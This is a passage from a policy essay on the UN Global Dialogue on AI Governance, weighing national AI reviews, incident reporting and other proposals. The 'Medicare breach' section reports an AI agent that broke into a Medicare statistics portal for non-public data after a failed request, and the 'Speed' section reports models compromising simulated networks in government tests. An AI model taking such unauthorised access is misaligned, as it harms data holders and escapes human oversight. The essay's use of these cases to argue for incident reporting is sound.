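In *Dialogue as Governance*, published in October 2026 on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns searched the national statements for common ground. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did refer to international human rights law, though Uruguay did so only when speaking for itself and not when speaking for the Group of 77 and China. They thought universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

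This is hard to reconcile with the Co-Chairs' third area of convergence, on human rights. A government can leave a subject out of a short statement without opposing it, and governments had accepted human rights as one of the Dialogue's subjects when they adopted the resolution by consensus. But they did not have to approve the Co-Chairs' summary, so we can't tell from it how many of them would endorse what it says about human rights.

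The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, co-organised an event in Geneva on stakeholder involvement in AI governance. Participants credited multilateral AI governance with creating places for exchange but said it had not made clear how stakeholders' contributions affect the results. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the Co-Chairs' stewardship and calls the first session a welcome beginning, but identifies gaps and asks for a more inclusive second one.

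Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, went further in a post on the Initiative's blog. They approved of the open consultations and the choice of two smaller countries as Co-Chairs. Their main objection was that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, although researchers and civil society had already documented many of the harms under discussion. They also complained that speakers seldom named the companies or governments responsible, and criticised the United States for staying outside the Dialogue or at its edge. Strickland did speak, so "at its edge" is the accurate description.

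The United Nations defends the lack of negotiation as "a deliberate design that allows every country to participate on equal footing". This defence has some merit, since a small mission would struggle to follow months of negotiations like those on the HLPF's 2026 declaration. Governments also have no text to vote against, whereas the United States voted against one at the HLPF in 2025. But as Global Partners Digital points out, the summary carries less political weight as a result. That was a reasonable trade-off for a first session, when attendance mattered most, but it will be harder to defend if later sessions produce only similar summaries.

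AI policy specialists were also divided when they met later in July, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. Several participants were cautiously positive, and more than one called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance worldwide. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

### The 2027 session and the review of the Compact

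On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs for the New York session of 3 and 4 May 2027.

Unlike López and Tammsaar, these Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, under paragraph 8 of the resolution. In an earlier draft, the President of the General Assembly would have appointed separate co-facilitators to lead talks on a resolution, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the final text, the Co-Chairs have to both run the Dialogue and find agreement among governments. They must take into account the earlier summaries and contributions from stakeholders, but only governments have to agree.

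This part of the Dialogue most resembles the HLPF's declaration, and it is an exception to the UN's description of the Dialogue as "not a negotiating forum". The resolution does not specify how long or detailed the understandings should be, or what happens if governments cannot agree. The four areas of convergence are an obvious starting point. Governments could probably accept the passage on capacity with few changes, but the United States may find the one on the UN's role difficult to accept.

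The understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, four months after the New York meeting. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" then decide whether to continue the terms of reference of both bodies.

The resolution provides for the Dialogue to meet every year and sets no end date, and the UN describes the Dialogue as a recurring annual mechanism. However, the resolution names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and does not specify whether the Dialogue would continue if the Assembly took no decision. Participants in the July meeting concluded that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, which is more definite than the resolution's text.

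## Would reviews like the forum's suit AI governance?

The first argument for national AI reviews is participation. Reviews at the HLPF are voluntary, and nearly all governments have presented one. Most countries have had little part in AI governance outside the UN, so a format that attracts almost all of them would be worth having for that reason alone. Taking part is also easy, since a government only has to volunteer and can choose what to report. A country without an AI law could describe its plans and ask for advice.

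Reviews of AI governance would have plenty of experience to draw on. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites an OECD count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. An official drafting a country's first AI law cannot read all of their texts, and the texts do not show which rules worked. Someone who has enforced such a law for two years could quickly explain which ones did.

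The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence also gave the idea some support. In paragraph 78 of its report, it called peer pressure and peer-to-peer learning "two elements that can spur accountability", though it was discussing AI governance in general and did not propose national reviews. It added that engaging the private sector was equally important, and that civil society and scientists were needed to keep governments and companies honest. At the HLPF, peer learning seems to work better than peer pressure. Other governments asked Rwanda for advice and got it, while the critical questions from civil society went unanswered.

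Explicit proposals for HLPF-style reviews of AI policy are hard to find, and direct assessments of the forum as a model for AI are almost as rare. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) give the clearest one in *AI Global Governance*, a draft study for Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. They assessed 17 mechanisms that the UN might imitate and advised against the HLPF, objecting that it has a vast mandate but few resources, lacks decision-making power, and can't change its working methods without negotiations between governments. But they praised the universal reach of its reviews. The study came out in April 2024 to inform the Advisory Body, which likened its proposed dialogue to the HLPF five months later.

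Canales and her co-authors judged each mechanism mainly by its effect on human rights. A review could do little to enforce rights and still help governments write better policy, so their verdict does not settle whether reviews would suit AI governance.

### What a national AI review could contain

A government could start with the Readiness Assessment Methodology from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Countries use this questionnaire to examine their AI laws, society, economy, education and research, and infrastructure. The Advisory Body named it as a tool for finding gaps at country level. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, suggested that the Scientific Panel could draw on it too.

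A readiness assessment mostly shows how well prepared a country is. A review would also have to cover what the government has done since the last review and what the results were. The following hypothetical outline shows what such a review might include.

| Part | What the government could report | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | AI laws in force, planned laws, enforcement cases | Read the published laws and decisions |
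| Oversight bodies | Staff, budget, technical expertise, powers to demand information from companies | Compare with budget documents |
| Government use | Systems that ministries use, audits, complaints | Compare with procurement records |
| Skills | AI graduates, training for officials and teachers | Compare with education statistics |
| Computing access | Public computing capacity, who may use it, reliance on foreign providers | Ask researchers and providers |
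| Incidents | Serious incidents, response times, lessons | Difficult without company records |

At the Geneva session, Rwanda's minister mentioned a new AI agency in a three-minute statement. In a review like the forum's, she would have had to say how many people work there and what they can demand from a company, and delegates could have read her answers beforehand.

### Goals and indicators

Without an equivalent of the SDG targets, governments would have little to measure an AI policy against. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats, officials and experts who met in February 2026 identified the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap.

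This would make reviews difficult to compare. Two governments could both report that developers test high-risk systems before release, when one means that companies fill in a checklist and the other that independent specialists spend weeks trying to make the system fail. Existing principles don't resolve the difference. Camelli and de Mooij find that none of the texts they cite from the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the UN gives governments a universal operational framework for designing, buying or auditing the AI they use themselves.

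A defender of reviews could reply that the SDG reviews also started before the statistics were ready, and that coverage of the indicators has since almost doubled. AI reviews could begin with simple facts, such as the number of inspectors or the computing capacity available to universities, and governments could agree on better measures later. A Royal Society workshop summary, *UN role in international AI governance*, suggests that the UN could usefully report on global gaps in data, computing and skills, and national reviews could supply some of the material.

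That is a good answer for skills and computing. It is less convincing for safety, because in 2016 governments had already agreed on the goals and lacked only the data, whereas they still disagree about what they are trying to achieve with AI, and more data will not settle that.

### Companies outside the reporting government's control

A few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, and more than 150 countries have no such data centres. Most governments would therefore be reporting on systems they did not build and cannot inspect. A government can explain which rules apply to a foreign chatbot, but it probably doesn't know how the developer tested it.

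The governments best placed to fill this gap may not volunteer. The United States has never presented a review at the HLPF and opposes global governance of AI. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, but it might not open its companies to questions from other delegations.

No government fully controls what it reports on at the HLPF either. Food prices, wars and the weather all affect poverty, but a review can still show how a country responded. Governments are also fully responsible for their own use of AI. A 2025 OECD survey of more than 200 such uses, cited by Camelli and de Mooij, found fragmented oversight and few ethical or audit conditions in procurement. If governments wanted to try national AI reviews, their own use of AI would be the best place to start, since each government could answer for every system it reported on.

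Companies could also report on themselves, and some already do. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the code of conduct that the G7 drew up for AI developers in its Hiroshima AI Process. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, examined the first round of reports and found that the flexible format had attracted a diverse group of participants and brought them internal benefits, but made the reports hard to compare. SDG reviews have similar strengths and weaknesses. Adding company reports to national ones would bring in the organisations that know most about the systems, but the companies would still choose what to disclose.

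### Speed

Mishra and Manger called the ten-month wait for the first Dialogue "an eternity in AI timelines". Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, show how fast models are improving. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised that network.

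If the HLPF is any guide, each country's reviews would be years apart. Countries have presented an average of just over two each since 2016. A description of a government's cyber defences that was accurate in spring 2026 could have been badly out of date by the end of the year. The Dialogue met once between April and December that year, and the country's next review might not have come until 2030.

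The Dialogue's length is another constraint. The speaking times at the HLPF session on Rwanda and Egypt added up to 48 minutes, and at that rate 36 countries would need more than 14 hours. The Dialogue lasts at most two days, which is about 12 hours of meetings on a usual UN schedule. If it heard ten countries a year instead, it would need nearly two decades to hear every UN member once.

Periodic reviews could still work for AI policy because they would cover laws and institutions, which change much more slowly than models do. A new regulator takes years to hire staff and bring its first cases, so a report every three or four years could follow its progress quite well. Between reports, the Scientific Panel could keep governments informed about AI capabilities. Countries could also question one another in small online groups between sessions, much as some already do in the peer-learning process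 on SDG reviews. Governments would need something faster as a warning system.

### Who would check?

Canales and colleagues concluded that attempts to close accountability gaps are unlikely to succeed "when based solely on reporting". They thought an effective UN mechanism would need agreed norms, a review process open to stakeholders, penalties and a way for people to seek redress. The HLPF's reviews include no penalties and no way to seek redress.

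Their study also describes stronger kinds of review, in which someone other than the reporting government has a recognised role in judging what it has done. Members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, agree to regular peer reviews. Independent experts on the UN's human rights treaty committees examine governments' reports, and evidence from civil society can change the outcome. In the Universal Periodic Review, countries make human rights recommendations to one another. None of these reviews guarantees compliance. Governments can ignore recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, and the treaty committees are short of money and have a backlog of cases.

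Supporters of voluntary reviews can argue that stricter checks would drive governments away. A country that expects a public verdict may decline to take part or report only its successes, whereas some governments have been frank at the HLPF without pressure. Outsiders could also check much of a national AI review without the UN's help. For example, lawyers can read a statute, and journalists can find out whether an oversight body has any staff.

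This argument fails for information companies hold. Neither delegates nor journalists could tell from a national review whether a developer had left out a dangerous test result or a security breach. Company self-reporting has the same problem. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) explains that a listing under the OECD framework is neither an endorsement nor a certification of compliance.

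### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows what national reviews could miss. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. While researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

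Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents released by the government. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message the next afternoon. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

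Suppose Australia had presented a national AI review at the Geneva session on 6 and 7 July. If the review had been due about a month earlier, as reviews were for the HLPF, officials would have finished it before the breach. The minister would have presented it 17 days after the breach without knowing that the breach had happened. The review could have described the AI Safety Institute, the government's plans for legislation and the security of its websites, and officials might have believed everything they wrote. A review by the United States, where OpenAI is based, would have been no more informative unless the company had already found the breach and told the US government.

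The review might still have helped, because another delegation could have asked how a foreign developer should report an incident and how quickly the warning would reach the people in charge. An honest answer might have exposed the weakness of relying on a public inbox, and officials would have had two months to fix it. This is the strongest argument for a review in this case, but it depends on someone asking the right question.

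Requiring companies to report incidents would have helped more directly. If OpenAI had been legally required to notify the government within three days of identifying the breach, Services Australia would have known by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email arrived. The law could also have named the office to receive the report. But even this requirement would not have brought the news to Geneva in July, because the documents do not show that OpenAI had identified the breach by then. For that, companies would also need to monitor their agents closely enough to notice such incidents within days.

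The law would also have to define an incident. Participants at the Royal Society workshop noted that it was unclear what counts as an AI-specific incident, since AI can amplify other kinds of harm. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the problem as a "security vulnerability", which could have put it outside a narrowly written AI law.

Australia has since moved towards such a duty. A government review recommended that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. It also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's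 Medicare breach* (2026).

A national review would be a sensible way to tell other countries how the new rules are working once they are in force. But governments can also share incidents without a formal review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told other governments about the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN in September, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

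### Other proposals for the Dialogue

Most proposals for strengthening the Dialogue would have governments agree on something together before, or instead of, reporting individually. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want governments to negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap over 24 months. It would have six annexes:

- a common framework for testing the most advanced models;
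- a declaration on AI and the integrity of public information;
- a framework for access to computing, data and skills;
- minimum standards for AI in public administration;
- a mechanism to help different regulatory systems work together;
- a paper on how to divide the work among international institutions.

The roadmap could supply the agreed standards that national reviews lack. With standards for public administration, for instance, a government could report which of its ministries met them and which did not. Camelli and de Mooij do not propose such reviews, and their warning against scripted national statements would apply to badly designed ones. Giving ministers ten minutes instead of three to read out achievements would hardly help, so any improvement would have to come from the written report and the questions.

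Their timetable already looks optimistic. They wanted the first Dialogue to secure political agreement on the roadmap's structure, but the Co-Chairs' summary listed only four general areas of convergence. The Co-Chairs' mandate for 2027 is to seek "common understandings", which could be much shorter and vaguer than six annexes. Even the HLPF's non-binding 2026 declaration took three months to negotiate.

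The Global Digital Rights Coalition's submission to the Dialogue (2026) called for a different kind of agreement, with recommendations on "red lines", uses of AI that governments should prohibit because they violate human rights law. It also asked for working groups between sessions, at least half of the speaking time for non-governmental participants, and regular reports on how their contributions had influenced the results. Red lines would be easier to review than most AI policies because a government either bans a practice or does not, though it would still have to show that it enforces the ban.

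Canales and colleagues wrote that if the UN clarified global norms on AI, it should also regularly monitor whether countries follow them, ideally through existing bodies such as the human rights mechanisms. Using existing bodies would spare small administrations another set of reports to write, but it would suit some subjects better than others. A human rights committee is well placed to examine police use of facial recognition, but it would need new expertise to judge the security of an AI agent.

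Secretary-General António Guterres has called for faster action than any of these proposals. On 23 November 2026 he urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls in the General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact, so governments could consider the idea then. Independent oversight would go much further than voluntary reviews, and the United States would probably resist it because it favours voluntary cooperation.
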